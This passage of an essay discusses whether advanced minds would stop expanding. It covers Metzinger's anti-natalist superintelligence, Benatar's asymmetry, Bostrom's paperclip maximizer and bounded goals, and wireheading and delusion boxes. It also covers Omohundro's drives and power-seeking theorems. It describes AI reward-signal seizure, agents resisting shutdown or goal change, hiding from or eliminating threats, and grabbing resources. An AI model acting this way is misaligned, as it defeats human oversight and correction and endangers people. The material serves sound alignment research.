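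He thinks they would do so because of "existence bias", which he considers the deepest human cognitive bias. Evolution produced creatures that will do almost anything to go on existing, even when it is irrational or against their own interest. He links this bias to what the Buddha called the craving for existence. The bias matters to the argument because the obvious objection to step 3 is that most people say they are glad to be alive. If existence bias distorts their judgement, what they say is weak evidence. But a bias in favour of life does not show that life is bad, just as a mother's bias towards her son does not show that he is a poor violinist. The machine would still need independent evidence about how much people and animals suffer, which the scenario assumes it has.

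Metzinger presents this as a thought experiment, says it is not a prediction, and assigns it no probability. He aims to show that a superior moral reasoner could conceivably arrive at anti-natalism from purely ethical motives. He also says that step 3 might be false, or that people might make it false through meditation, new drugs or neurotechnology. The superintelligence might also redesign human brains to make life worth living.

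The move from step 4 to step 5 is also uncertain. Suppose a life contains 60 units of happiness and 10 of suffering, and each unit of suffering counts *w* times as much as a unit of happiness. The life is worth 60 − 10*w*, which is positive when *w* is below 6, so someone can give suffering five times the weight of happiness and still think this life worth having. To reach step 7, the machine must either find that most lives are much worse than this one or give suffering more than six times the weight of happiness. Metzinger asks whether the machine would give avoiding suffering absolute or only relative priority, and leaves the question open.

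Gloor, in *A reply to Thomas Metzinger’s BAAN thought experiment*, objects that the outcome depends on what the builders told the machine to do. He doubts that there is one correct way to teach an AI to solve ethics. If the machine inferred people's values from their choices, it would never conclude that they suffer from existence bias, because it would count their attachment to life as one of their values. A machine that worked out what people would want if they were better informed and more consistent could resolve their inconsistencies in many ways, with different results. Gloor also thinks that Metzinger leaves out people's life goals and the meaning they find in them. For example, a mountaineer may spend weeks cold and frightened on a climb and still regard it as the best thing she ever did.

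Gloor's objection matters especially because Metzinger is not a moral realist. He says that there are no moral facts for the machine to discover, and that the machine only makes human intuitions consistent with one another and with the evidence. A superintelligence that started from another species' values might therefore reason equally well and reach a different conclusion, so the scenario gives no reason to expect anti-natalism from minds in general.

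Metzinger also claims that a fully rational superintelligence would have no trouble ending itself if it saw good reasons to, or if it saw no positive reason to continue. The first half is plausible, since an agent without existence bias would lack one obstacle to ending itself. The second half is weaker, because lacking a reason to continue doesn't give an agent a reason to stop. A benevolent agent like Metzinger's would also probably have an instrumental reason to continue, since it wants to reduce suffering and can do so only while it exists. He suggests that it may already have solved the problem of suffering for itself, in which case continuing to exist would not make it suffer.

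### Is it better never to have existed?

Steps 3 and 4 of Metzinger's scenario have a long history. In *The Essays of Arthur Schopenhauer* (Project Gutenberg, 2004), Schopenhauer says that pain is "positive" and happiness "negative". He means that we feel pain directly, while happiness is only the satisfaction of a desire or the end of pain. On this account, a good life is one with little suffering, and no amount of pleasure can make up for suffering because pleasure is only relief. He asks readers who think pleasure outweighs pain to compare the feelings of two animals, one of which is eating the other. He thinks it would have been better if the Earth had stayed as lifeless as the moon.

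Schopenhauer also thought that intelligence increases suffering. He argued that an animal feels only its present pain, but a human remembers past pain, dreads future pain, knows that death is coming, and is bored when nothing is wrong. This would help explain why a more advanced mind might find existence less bearable. But he was describing evolved minds, in which fear and boredom come with foresight. An engineer might build a mind that could predict a disaster in detail without dreading it. The claim that all happiness is relief is doubtful even for humans. Someone who unexpectedly hears beautiful music can enjoy it without having suffered from its absence.

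Step 6, that nobody can suffer from not existing, does not favour non-existence by itself, because nobody can enjoy not existing either. The philosopher David Benatar supplies the missing argument in *Why it is better never to come into existence*. He argues that pain is bad and pleasure is good for anyone who exists, but that the absence of pain is good even if nobody is there to experience it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if someone is deprived of it.

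By ordinary accounting, a life with 100 units of pleasure and 1 of pain is 99 units better than nothing. For Benatar, the 100 units are no advantage over never existing, because a person who never exists does not miss them, but the single unit of pain is a disadvantage, because its absence would have been good. He concludes that it would have been better for this person never to exist, and that the same is true of every life that contains any pain. This makes his argument far stronger than Metzinger's, since it does not depend on whether most lives are good or bad overall. He also argues that people judge the quality of their own lives unreliably, much as Metzinger does with existence bias.

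A serious reply is that Benatar judges the two absences by different standards. He counts the absence of pain as good even when nobody exists, but does not count the absence of pleasure as bad unless someone exists to be deprived of it. If an absence can be good or bad without affecting anyone, then the absence of pleasure is bad, and if it must affect someone, then the absence of pain is not good, so the asymmetry disappears either way. Philosophy Now's *The Goodness of Existence* gives Benatar's view that someone need not exist to benefit from the absence of pain, but a critic can then ask why someone must exist to lose out from the absence of pleasure.

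Few people mourn the absence of joy on Mars, but most would be sorry to learn that creatures were suffering there, and Benatar can appeal to this common intuition. A simpler explanation may be that people feel a stronger duty to prevent misery than to create happiness, which would not make missing happiness worth nothing. *Hooray for babies* also argues that the asymmetry lacks sufficient support and may leave out relevant factors.

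Benatar's asymmetry compares starting a life with never starting it. Even if he is right, it does not follow that an agent that already exists should end itself, because doing so may deprive it of pleasures it would have had. The asymmetry is also no reason to avoid building machines that feel nothing, so an anti-natalist superintelligence could refuse to create sentient beings and still send insentient probes to every star in the galaxy.

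### What if there are moral truths?

Moral realists, who believe that moral facts don't depend on what anyone wants, can reply to the orthogonality thesis. If suffering is bad, and if nobody can fully understand this without being moved by it, then a sufficiently rational mind would come to care about suffering whatever its original goals. The sand-counter would stop counting because it had learned something about value that its programmers didn't know.

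Bostrom answers that the thesis could survive even if all of this were true. By intelligence he means skill at planning, which an agent could have without whatever else full rationality requires. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it falls on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache next Wednesday. Parfit considers this irrational, but the man could still be an excellent planner, for example by scheduling all his dental work for Tuesdays. Similarly, an agent could be blind to moral truth and still be excellent at building probes.

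The realist may doubt that a mind could so easily have one ability without the other. A mind that can discover the laws of physics has to recognise when evidence supports a theory, and perhaps the same sensitivity to reasons would show it that suffering is a reason to do something about it. If so, brilliant engineers with no moral understanding might be rare, but they would still be possible, and a single one might be enough to fill a galaxy.

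Moral truth would make advanced minds stop only if they discovered it, it moved them strongly enough to override all their other goals, and it favoured stopping. If the correct view is that happiness is good and more of it is better, a mind that understood ethics perfectly would have a moral reason to spread. A truth that favoured stopping would have to include something like Benatar's asymmetry, or the claim that suffering always outweighs happiness. It would also have to permit an agent to stop while others elsewhere went on suffering.

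### Why a pessimist might expand

Hartmann recognized this last problem. He agreed with Schopenhauer that existence brings more pain than pleasure, but thought it useless for individuals to give up the will to live. In his metaphysics, a single being, the Unconscious, underlies everything, and its will keeps the world in existence. One person's death leaves that will as strong as before. Even if all of humanity died out by refusing to have children, he argued, the Unconscious would take the next opportunity to produce humans or something like them, and the misery would start again.

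His solution was for everyone to stop willing at once. For this to work, most of the will active in the world would have to be concentrated in humanity, so that humanity could outweigh the rest. People would have to feel the misery of existence so deeply that their longing for non-existence overcame every other motive. And people everywhere would need communications good enough to decide simultaneously. Once they did, the whole cosmos would vanish. Until that day, Hartmann wanted people to throw themselves into life and progress, since only further development could bring it about.

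Few people now accept Hartmann's metaphysics, and it would not explain a quiet sky anyway, because if an ancient civilization had succeeded, the universe would no longer exist. Hartmann also believed that advanced species are so rare, and stars develop so slowly, that another such species was extremely unlikely to exist at the same time as humanity. That rarity conflicts with the first premise of the argument that advanced minds stop, which is that many such civilizations arose.

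But his objection to the extinction of a single species does not depend on the metaphysics. If suffering is bad wherever it occurs, a pessimistic civilization that ended all life on its own planet would have ended only a tiny part of it. Life might evolve there again, and animals might be suffering on thousands of other worlds. Metzinger makes a similar point about Earth, where wild animals would go on suffering even if every human became a "vegan Buddha". He also fears that someone could create enormous numbers of conscious digital copies that experience their own existence as painful or humiliating. A civilization that shared this fear would have a strong reason to find out what other civilizations were building, and perhaps to stop them.

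A consistent pessimist might therefore launch probes to prevent suffering on other worlds, though the same concern might lead others to stay at home. Crossing the galaxy would take little time compared with the hundreds of millions of years that animals can suffer on a single planet. A civilization with this aim would have to watch habitable worlds for as long as life could arise on them, or make those worlds uninhabitable. Neither task obviously requires enclosing a star, so the civilization might be hard to see from a distance even though it had spread.

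Some pessimists would stay at home. One that was willing to persuade others to stop having offspring, but not to kill them, could do nothing for animals, which cannot be persuaded. Another might fear that its probes would carry microbes to lifeless worlds or develop into beings that could suffer. Metzinger has long argued for a moratorium on creating artificial consciousness because of the suffering it might cause, and a civilization that took this caution far enough might not build self-copying machines. But a mind could share the pessimists' view of suffering without accepting any of these reasons not to interfere or take risks.

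Animal life on Earth is some evidence that no capable civilization of pessimists set out long ago to end suffering throughout the galaxy. Animals that can probably feel pain have lived here for several hundred million years, which would have given such a civilization ample time to reach them.

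## What does an agent do once its goal is complete?

An agent could also stop because it has finished what it wanted to do, even if it doesn't think existence is bad. Whether it ever finishes depends on exactly what it wants. For example, two agents that both want to make art may differ enormously in how much matter they can use.

### How much art is enough?

Suppose the art is mosaic, and one agent wants a single mosaic made to a fixed design. It assigns a utility of 1 to the finished piece and 0 to everything else, so its utility can't exceed 1. The mosaic might require a few tonnes of stone.

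Another agent wants as many mosaics as possible. Its utility grows in proportion to the matter it controls, without limit, so the hundred-billionth star is worth as much to it as the first. Writers on AI call such an agent a maximizer, and their usual example is a machine that makes as many paperclips as possible.

An agent might also want many mosaics but value each new one less than the last. For example, its utility might rise by 1 each time the number of mosaics doubles. If each mosaic weighed a kilogram and the agent could somehow make tiles out of hydrogen, a star like the Sun would give it a utility of about 101, and a hundred billion such stars would give it about 137. The rest of the galaxy would therefore add only about a third to what the agent could have at home, but that is still a gain. Bostrom points out that expanding may also take very few resources, since the agent, like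 Tipler's civilization, has to build only one probe itself.

An agent might also want mosaics only within a certain region, such as its home planet. It would then value matter elsewhere only as a means to that end.

The agent that wants the best possible mosaic is the hardest to classify. It wants only one mosaic, but in practice it may use as much matter as the agent that wants as many mosaics as possible. A mosaic of a million tiles in 100 colours has 10 to the power of 2 million possible designs, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so no computer could compare every design. Unless the agent can prove that it has found the best design, it can always use more computing power to look for a better one.

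The same distinctions apply to a mind that turns matter into computers. It could finish calculating the trillionth digit of pi, but it could never finish calculating as many digits as possible. Settling an unsolved mathematical conjecture has an end, but the agent cannot tell in advance when it will get there.

### When the agent is the last raw material

A maximizer may well dismantle itself, as the statue-making machine does when it melts down its own foundry. Once a maximizer has used up everything else, only its own computers and factories are left to convert.

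*Universal Paperclips*, a 2017 browser game by Frank Lantz, can end with an AI dismantling itself. The player is an AI that makes paperclips, at first to sell, and eventually turns the Earth and then the rest of the universe into them. Some of its self-copying probes change their goals and become enemies called Drifters. According to the Universal Paperclips Wiki, when no matter is left, the defeated Drifters offer the player exile in a new universe. A player who refuses gives up some memory, then takes apart the probes, drones, factories, strategy engine, quantum computers, processors and finally the remaining memory. Each step recovers a small amount of clips or wire. The player then has to make the last paperclips by hand, according to the wiki's *Disassemble Memory* page.

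A real maximizer would have no outside player to bend the last wire into paperclips, so some small machine would have to remain. Before dismantling its last computers, it would also need to be almost certain that there was nothing more to find. Suppose those computers would yield 1,000 paperclips, and it sees a one-in-a-million chance that keeping them will let it find matter for a trillion more. Keeping them would then yield a million paperclips on average, so it should dismantle them only when that chance falls below one in a billion. The Drifters' offer is a similar opportunity, since a new universe would yield vastly more paperclips than the last computers. A maximizer that cared about paperclips in any universe should refuse only if it had very little trust in the Drifters.

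Whether the agent dismantles its last machines also depends on whether its goal requires the paperclips to last. If it counts every paperclip ever made, including those later destroyed, it can turn its last guard machines into paperclips too. If it wants as many paperclips as possible to go on existing, it may need to keep some machines as guards, because they would be more useful protecting paperclips than becoming them.

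The machines might also refuse to dismantle themselves. In a comment on *The last paperclip*, a story on the forum LessWrong, one reader objects that once the probes began turning each other into paperclips, natural selection would favour those that put their own survival first. Good error correction could keep the mutations that produce such probes rare, but they could occur in any of an enormous number of copies.

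This would not help explain a natural-looking sky, because the dismantling comes last. A Rational Animations video script on how to take over the universe starts with taking Mercury apart to build a swarm of solar collectors and ends with sending probes to as many as 4 billion galaxies. Bostrom expects the spread to continue until the accelerating expansion of the universe puts the remaining matter out of reach. A maximizer that began billions of years ago would still be at work today. Even if it had already dismantled its machinery in the regions it had used up, astronomers looking there would find paperclips instead of stars.

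### Can an agent be sure that it has finished?

Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* (2014) that even an agent with a limited goal, like the one that wants a single mosaic, may carry on after achieving it. He imagines an AI that wants to make a million paperclips. If it reasons sensibly about evidence, it never completely rules out having failed, since it might have miscounted or its memories might be false. It therefore expects slightly more utility from carrying on than from stopping. It can make spares if it wants at least a million paperclips, or recount them and build better counting instruments if it wants exactly a million.

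Suppose the agent has finished the mosaic but thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that it laid a tile of the wrong colour without noticing. An inspection that finds and corrects 999 out of every 1,000 such mistakes would reduce the chance of an uncorrected one to one in a billion. Expected utility would rise from 0.999999 to 0.999999999, a tiny but positive gain of about a millionth of the mosaic's value. An equally good inspection with different instruments would then gain about a billionth, and the next about a trillionth. If inspections require the agent to give up nothing it cares about, and nothing else it could do is worth more, it should go on building instruments forever.

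Inspecting the mosaic is useful to this agent only if it could lead to a repair, because the agent wants the mosaic to be right and has no separate wish to be sure that it is. For some doubts, no inspection could lead to a repair. If the agent's whole experience were an illusion, for example, it could not discover this by building a larger telescope inside the illusion.

Inspections can also do harm. Suppose each one has a one in 100 million chance of ruining the mosaic beyond repair. The first inspection is still worthwhile, because it gains about a hundred times as much as it risks. The next would gain a billionth and risk ten billionths, so the agent should leave the mosaic alone. It might still build computers elsewhere to design a safer inspection, and Bostrom imagines an AI building a huge computer to clarify its own thinking. But an agent with a fragile product has some reason to be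 careful about large projects near that product.

The argument becomes stronger if the agent wants the mosaic to last as long as possible. Its goal is then never complete, because it must keep protecting the mosaic from earthquakes, thieves and eventually the death of its star. Similarly, the VoxEU commentary *AI and the paperclip problem* notes that an AI asked for a set number of paperclips might worry that people would use them up, and might try to eliminate anyone who could.

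The philosopher John Danaher, in an essay on Bostrom's book for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, says he does not know what to make of these possibilities and finds it hard to say how outlandish one must be before we can justifiably ignore it. His hesitation seems fair for real machines. Bostrom's argument assumes an agent that acts on any gain, however small, but a machine that rounded its probabilities to 15 decimal places would calculate no gain from further inspections after the first few.

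### What would make it halt?

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom writes that the AI has no reason to stop unless it has a special kind of motivation or its final goal penalizes plans that affect too much of the world. Such a penalty can be a fixed loss of utility for each unit of resources used. Suppose the mosaic agent loses a hundred-millionth of a unit of utility for every asteroid it uses, and each inspection takes one asteroid. It will make one inspection, for a gain of about a millionth, and then halt, because the next would gain only a billionth, which is less than the penalty.

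If the agent also counts running its machines as a loss, it should switch off its own computers once the mosaic is finished and the remaining risks are small, because they then achieve almost nothing. If even idle computers count as a loss, it should take them apart. Bostrom mentions a similar case in the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its brain, which it no longer needs. An agent like this comes closest to the original picture of a mind that finishes its work and ends itself. Unlike a maximizer, it could do so before using much matter.

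An agent will stop only if it cares about some downside of continuing. Having many goals isn't enough, although it does explain why people don't spend their lives recounting paperclips. Someone who counts all day has no time for friends or music. But an agent with a thousand modest goals could serve all of them better with more resources, so it would stop counting and keep acquiring. A goal that conflicts with acquisition itself, such as leaving other planets untouched, would give it a reason to hold back.

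A penalty for using resources can also have loopholes. If it applies only to asteroids that the agent uses itself, the agent can avoid it by building a second machine that has no such penalty.

Satisficing, a term from the economist Herbert Simon, means accepting an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. Danaher considers two versions. In one, the agent aims for a range, such as 800,000 to 1.5 million paperclips. Bostrom's argument still applies, because the agent can doubt whether it is within the range. In the other, the agent is content once success is probable enough, for example 95%. The mosaic agent would pass that threshold as soon as it laid the last tile, and would then have no reason to inspect anything.

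Bostrom replies that the agent might not reach 95% in a way humans would find natural. One plan might use a single robot and have a 97% chance of success, while another turns the planet into robots and has a 99.99% chance. The satisficing rule allows either. The agent might even build a maximizer to do the job for it. Requiring the agent to choose the acceptable plan that uses the least would decide between them, but that brings back a penalty for using resources. An agent that took the first acceptable plan it thought of would probably choose something modest, since simple plans are usually easier to find. The lack of certainty is a serious weakness for an engineer who needs a guarantee, but it matters less in explaining how some minds might come to halt.

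Deadlines limit what an agent can gain from distant resources. Suppose the mosaic counts only if it is complete and correct 100 years from now. A probe that travels at a tenth of the speed of light and reports by radio can visit a star about nine light-years away and report back in time, so only a handful of star systems are useful. After the deadline, nothing the agent does can change the result. This limit requires a fixed date. An agent that simply wants the mosaic done as soon as possible will not spend time on distant stars before finishing it, but may begin its endless inspections afterwards. Even with a fixed date, an agent with nothing left to gain has no reason to prefer halting to carrying on, and any self-copying machines it built before the deadline may go on copying themselves.

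Impatience has a weaker effect than a deadline. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group post on Bostrom's chapter, suggests that short time horizons should make long-term investments less attractive. Bostrom shows that this need not end an expansion that is already going well. Suppose an agent values everything 1% less for each year it has to wait, and can always launch a probe that uses 1 unit of resources and soon returns 2. For a launch in 100 years, the resources used are worth about 0.37 units today and the return about 0.73, so the launch is still worth making. But this depends on quick returns, because the same agent would give practically no weight to a return that took 40,000 years to arrive, as with Tipler's slowest probes.

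An agent whose goal concerns only one region may still expand beyond it. Bostrom considers a superintelligence that cares only about what happens on its home planet. It could use matter from elsewhere to build computers that work out how to make the best use of the planet, and to build ever stronger defences around it. Keeping such an agent at home would require limiting its actions as well as its goal, for example with a rule against ever using matter from another planet.

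Readers of the same post propose several limits of this kind, on computing time, energy and the area where the AI may act. One concedes that Bostrom discusses very similar ideas and still thinks such an AI would be extremely difficult to constrain. A strict limit might also defeat the agent's purpose by preventing it from going out to deflect an asteroid heading for the mosaic.

### Agents that seize their own reward signal

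Some agents may be able to finish much sooner. A reinforcement learner such as AIXI is built to maximize reward, not to complete the mosaic. Its designers send the reward when it does good work, but if it can set the signal itself, it no longer needs to do the work. This is called wireheading, after rats that neglected to eat because they could stimulate the pleasure centres of their brains through a wire. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) distinguishes wireheading, in which an agent interferes with the measurement of reward, from the exploitation of a badly chosen reward.

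*AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of idealized learning agents, includes a small grid world with one special tile. An agent that steps on it can replace every later reward with the largest whole number that the programming language handles safely, roughly 10¹⁶, which is more than it could ever collect by doing the intended task.

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), examine the temptation more generally. They give agents modelled on AIXI access to a "delusion box", which can change what an agent observes before the observation reaches it. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, and the agent expects an average of 0.5 from honest work. Let *P* be the probability it gives to the box being real. Using the box is worth at least *P*, since the agent can set its reward to 1 if the box works. Ring and Orseau generously allow that honest work would earn the full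 reward of 1 if there were no box, so avoiding the box is worth at most

*P* × 0.5 + (1 − *P*) × 1 = 1 − 0.5*P*

The agent will therefore use the box by the time *P* exceeds two-thirds.

Ring and Orseau argue that two other kinds of agent would use the box too. An agent that wants to observe its goal being achieved can feed itself the right observations, if that is quicker than achieving the goal. One that wants to predict its observations correctly can make them perfectly regular. But an agent that wants knowledge would avoid using the box constantly, because it would learn nothing about the world from signals it made up. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) notes that these arguments are not complete proofs, and Ring and Orseau present most of them as arguments rather than theorems.

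Whether an agent gains anything from the delusion box depends on whether it values its observations or the world. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) distinguishes the "inner reward", the true value of the state of the world, from the reward the agent observes and can corrupt. Hibbard's remedy is to define utility over the agent's model of the world. If such an agent wanted a mosaic, it would know that a false image of the mosaic left the wall bare. It would need an accurate model, but *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* points out that an agent with a bad model has simpler problems, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer.

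An agent that has seized control of its reward may still have a reason to act, according to Ring and Orseau's analysis of mortal agents, whose programs can be rewritten by their environment. Such an agent gets full reward at every step until something alters it, so its only remaining goal is to stay unaltered. In the simplified case they analyse, a reinforcement learner with a delusion box, which lets it falsify its own observations, has the same optimal behaviour as an agent whose only goal is to survive. It can also keep watch for danger, because it needs to falsify only the reward and can leave its other observations intact.

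The value of protection depends on how far ahead the agent looks. If it gets a reward of 1 every year and has a one-in-a-million chance of destruction each year, it can expect a total reward of about a million. Reducing the risk to one in a billion would raise the total to about a billion, whereas the mosaic agent gained only a millionth of its total from the same reduction. But the reinforcement learner that Ring and Orseau describe counts only the rewards within a fixed number of steps. If it looked 100 years ahead, the lower risk would add only about 0.005 to a total of almost 100. It would still prefer to be safer, because it has no other use for its resources, but even a small penalty for effort could leave it idle.

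Danaher's account of Bostrom's view compares the agent to a junkie who devotes great ingenuity to getting the next fix and would take control of every available resource to get it. Taking control of resources is one way to be safe, but Ring and Orseau mention hiding and negotiating, as well as eliminating threats, as ways an agent might reach a safe state in which to use its delusion box. They also show that an agent bent on survival may give up exploring. It may never test its belief that a certain action would be fatal, and if it believed this about leaving home, it would stay there.

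Lasting safety may not take much matter either. An agent with a constant risk of destruction will almost certainly die eventually, but *Indefinite survival through backup copies* (Sandberg and Armstrong, 2012) shows that it can have some chance of surviving forever if the number of its copies grows with the logarithm of time. Suppose each copy has a one-in-ten chance of destruction per century, independently of the others, and the agent replaces its losses every century. It would need only 12 copies after 100 million years and 16 after 10 billion. The copies would have to be far apart, perhaps around different stars, but 16 small machines would be undetectable from another galaxy. An agent that wanted the greatest possible chance of survival would make more. One that cared only about reward in its own original circuits would not benefit from copies and would have to rely on defences.

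It may also matter whether the reward has an upper limit. Ring and Orseau cap it at 1, so an agent that seizes its reward signal cannot raise it above that. If the reward could be any number that fit in the agent's memory, each extra bit would double the largest possible reward, and the agent would want to convert everything within reach into memory.

If an agent did fall idle, its builders would also stop getting the work they wanted from it. Unless it had killed or disabled them, they could switch it off and build another that was harder to satisfy.

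## Do most goals give a reason to acquire more resources?

An agent that has finished a mosaic stops only if it cares about some downside of continuing. The main argument against the view that advanced minds stop expanding is that few goals include such a downside, while nearly all give an agent a use for more matter and energy. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, agents with very different final goals share some instrumental goals, such as survival and resource acquisition. A mind that wanted mosaics and one that wanted mathematical proofs would both have a reason to launch probes. Anyone who thinks that advanced minds stop expanding must then explain why nearly all of them have a stronger reason not to expand.

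### Omohundro's chess robot

Bostrom credits the idea to two papers by Stephen Omohundro. According to the abstract of *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008), sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", which are tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. In a conference talk on the paper, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) gives the example of a robot that only wants to play chess. The robot will try to stop anyone from switching it off or changing its goal, because it would then play no more chess. It will also try to acquire space, time, free energy and matter, because an agent can achieve almost any goal better with more of them.

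The robot has no built-in concern for anyone it hurts. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) lists trade, manipulation, theft and murder among the ways such a system might get others' resources.

Omohundro expects advanced machines to reason like this because other ways of choosing can be exploited. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could keep spending money to travel in circles without being better off. A machine that could rewrite itself would have a reason to remove such flaws, and would end up behaving as if it maximized expected utility. Bostrom is less sure that an agent would remove them all. If it doesn't expect anyone to offer it bets that exploit its incoherent beliefs, it may lose little by keeping some of them, and it saves the effort of correcting them. An agent that isn't perfectly coherent could still see that matter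 is useful.

### Why a modest amount may not be enough

Bostrom finds the word "drive" misleading because it suggests an inner urge. Few people have a drive to fill in their tax returns, but people with many different goals do it to avoid trouble. In his version of the thesis, certain things make an agent more likely to achieve its goal across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them.

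Survival is one of these things, but it matters less to software than to people. An agent that can copy itself may not care which copy survives, as long as some agent with the same goal does. It could dismantle one of its bodies, or nearly all of them, without giving up its goal.

Bostrom anticipates the objection that a superintelligence without rivals would want only modest resources, perhaps enough to run its mind and a virtual world. After all, people often accumulate wealth to gain status, and a solitary mind has nobody to impress. He replies that mature technology could convert matter and energy into almost anything an agent might want, including faster thought, additional lives, backups and defences. Expanding also takes only one successful self-copying probe, so even a small benefit might justify it.

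Bostrom allows for exceptions. An agent may not find acquisition worthwhile if it lacks probes that take few resources to build, or if it cannot turn raw matter into anything useful. A latecomer may find that others have already taken everything within reach. An agent that suspects other powerful superintelligences exist has to consider how they would react, which Bostrom admits nobody yet understands well. He adds that even a superintelligence without rivals might avoid developing a technology, for example because it has a final goal that forbids it, or because it fears that its own organization could break apart and misuse the technology.

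The latecomer exception cannot explain a natural-looking sky, because the agents that arrived first would have filled it. The exception for hidden rivals might explain it, because an agent that sees no engineered stars still cannot be sure that it is alone, and may decide that staying small is safest.

### Taking a region the agent does not care about

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, prove when an agent will take resources from a place it doesn't care about. They divide the universe into regions. At each step, the agent chooses an action in every region, and these actions can use or produce resources. The agent's utility is the sum of the values it assigns to each region's final state. It is indifferent to a region if it values all of that region's possible final states equally.

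A "cheap lunch" is a series of actions in one region that gives back whatever it uses and produces something extra. Building solar panels is an example, because they eventually generate more energy than it took to make them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that if a region the agent is indifferent to offers a cheap lunch, and the proceeds would let the agent achieve a better result elsewhere than it could without them, then every optimal strategy takes resources from that region.

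Their "Bit Universe" is simple enough to work out by hand. Each region is a row of bits. The agent can gain one unit of energy by burning any bit, which permanently destroys it, or use one unit to flip a 0 to a 1. Suppose the agent wants as many 1s as possible in its home region, which starts with four 0s. A distant region that the agent doesn't care about also contains four bits.

If the agent uses only its home region, it has to burn two bits to get enough energy to flip the other two to 1. If it burns the four distant bits instead, it can flip all four bits at home to 1. It therefore destroys everything in the distant region, even though that isn't one of its goals.

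The result changes if the home region already contains four 1s. The agent may still burn the distant bits, because doing so doesn't harm its goal, but it no longer has a reason to. An agent that has completed its goal, and is certain that it has, is in the same position.

The agent may also spare the distant region if it values leaving it untouched. Burning the distant bits gains it two extra 1s at home, so it will burn them if it values an untouched region at 1, but not if it values one at 3. Another of the theorems shows that caring slightly about a region doesn't protect it when its resources are worth more elsewhere.

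Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the model to answer Tipler's claim that resources are so abundant that powerful agents would leave humanity alone. They reply that plentiful resources elsewhere are no reason to spare the Earth, where each square metre of land receives roughly 10 million joules of sunlight a day. An agent would spare it only if taking its resources used up more than they were worth, or if the agent cared about what happened there. By the same reasoning, an agent whose own star gives it enough energy to live on could still use the energy of the next star.

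The model leaves out several things that could make an agent stop acquiring resources. Its agent cares only about how the universe ends up, so it doesn't mind effort or delay for their own sake. Extra resources can never harm it, and it always finds the best strategy, however complicated. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that the theorems are not difficult and will look trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument obvious. The theorems are still useful because they specify the conditions for taking a region's resources, but they don't establish how many goals meet those conditions.

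### Counting goals

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) compare how many goals favour one action over another, to find actions that are optimal for most goals. Their agent moves among a finite number of states. Its goal is represented by a reward function, which gives each state a reward, and it follows whatever policy earns the most.

Suppose an agent can shut itself down or keep running. If it keeps running, it can settle permanently in a workshop or a library. It cares only about its average reward over the long run, so only where it ends up matters. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to shutdown, the workshop and the library. Shutdown gets the highest reward in two of them, and the agent does better to keep running in the other four. With 99 places to settle instead of two, shutdown would be best in only 1% of the ways to assign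 100 different rewards.

The general proof relies on swapping rewards. If a reward function makes shutdown best, exchanging the rewards for shutdown and the workshop produces one that makes going to the workshop best. Each reward function that favours shutdown can therefore be paired with its own counterpart that favours running, so those that favour shutdown can't be in the majority.

Turner and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the video game Pac-Man. Running into a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive keeps thousands of other outcomes available. Most reward functions therefore make it best to avoid the ghost, even if they are unrelated to the game's normal score.

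They also measure how much an agent can achieve from a given state, which they call the state's power. It is an average over reward functions:

Power(*s*) = the average of ((1 − γ) / γ) × (*V**(*s*) − *R*(*s*))

Here *V**(*s*) is the highest total reward the agent can earn starting from state *s*, and *R*(*s*) is the reward for *s* itself, which the agent can no longer affect. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the agent gives to later rewards. The factor in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If each reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, an agent stuck in one state has a power of 1/2, and an agent that can settle in either of two states has a power of 2/3.

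The action that gives an agent more power is not always the better one for most goals. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives an example in which one action leads to a power of 3/4 and another to 2/3, but the first is optimal only a third of the time. The same numbers can arise when one road leads to three towns and another reaches only two of them, but slightly sooner. The first road offers more choice, but a traveller should take it only if the third town is the best, which happens one time in three. Similarly, gathering more resources may only delay an agent that already has enough to achieve its goal.

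These results count more strongly against immediate self-dismantling than against halting. An agent that dismantles itself at once loses every other option. But if it can first build any one of a thousand different monuments and then dismantle itself, it has a thousand possible endings. If its rewards depend on what it leaves behind, the swapping argument does not necessarily favour survival.

An agent can also halt in many different states. Turner and colleagues point out that a robot will tend not to stay in any particular spot in a room, because there are so many other spots, but this does not mean that it will tend to keep moving. Similarly, even if few reward functions would make an agent stop expanding at exactly seven stars, many could make it stop somewhere. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal agents that care enough about the future tend to accumulate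 resources.

One argument for the conjecture is that more matter can be arranged in more ways. Suppose an agent can leave a star alone or turn it into any of nine structures, so that each star has ten possible states. Three stars then have 1,000 possible arrangements, and only ten of these leave the second and third stars alone. If the agent gives every arrangement a different reward, and every ranking of the arrangements is equally likely, there is a 99% chance that its favourite changes at least one of those two stars.

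But an agent that cared only about its own star would give equal rewards to all 100 arrangements of the other two. Very few possible reward functions are like this, but actual goals might often be. A parent who wants a child to recover from an illness usually has no preference about the arrangement of a distant star.

### Possible goals and likely goals

When Turner and colleagues say "most", they count each way of assigning the rewards once. They acknowledge that some may be far more likely than others, since designers usually try to give a machine a good goal. A result about most possible goals therefore doesn't establish what most advanced minds want.

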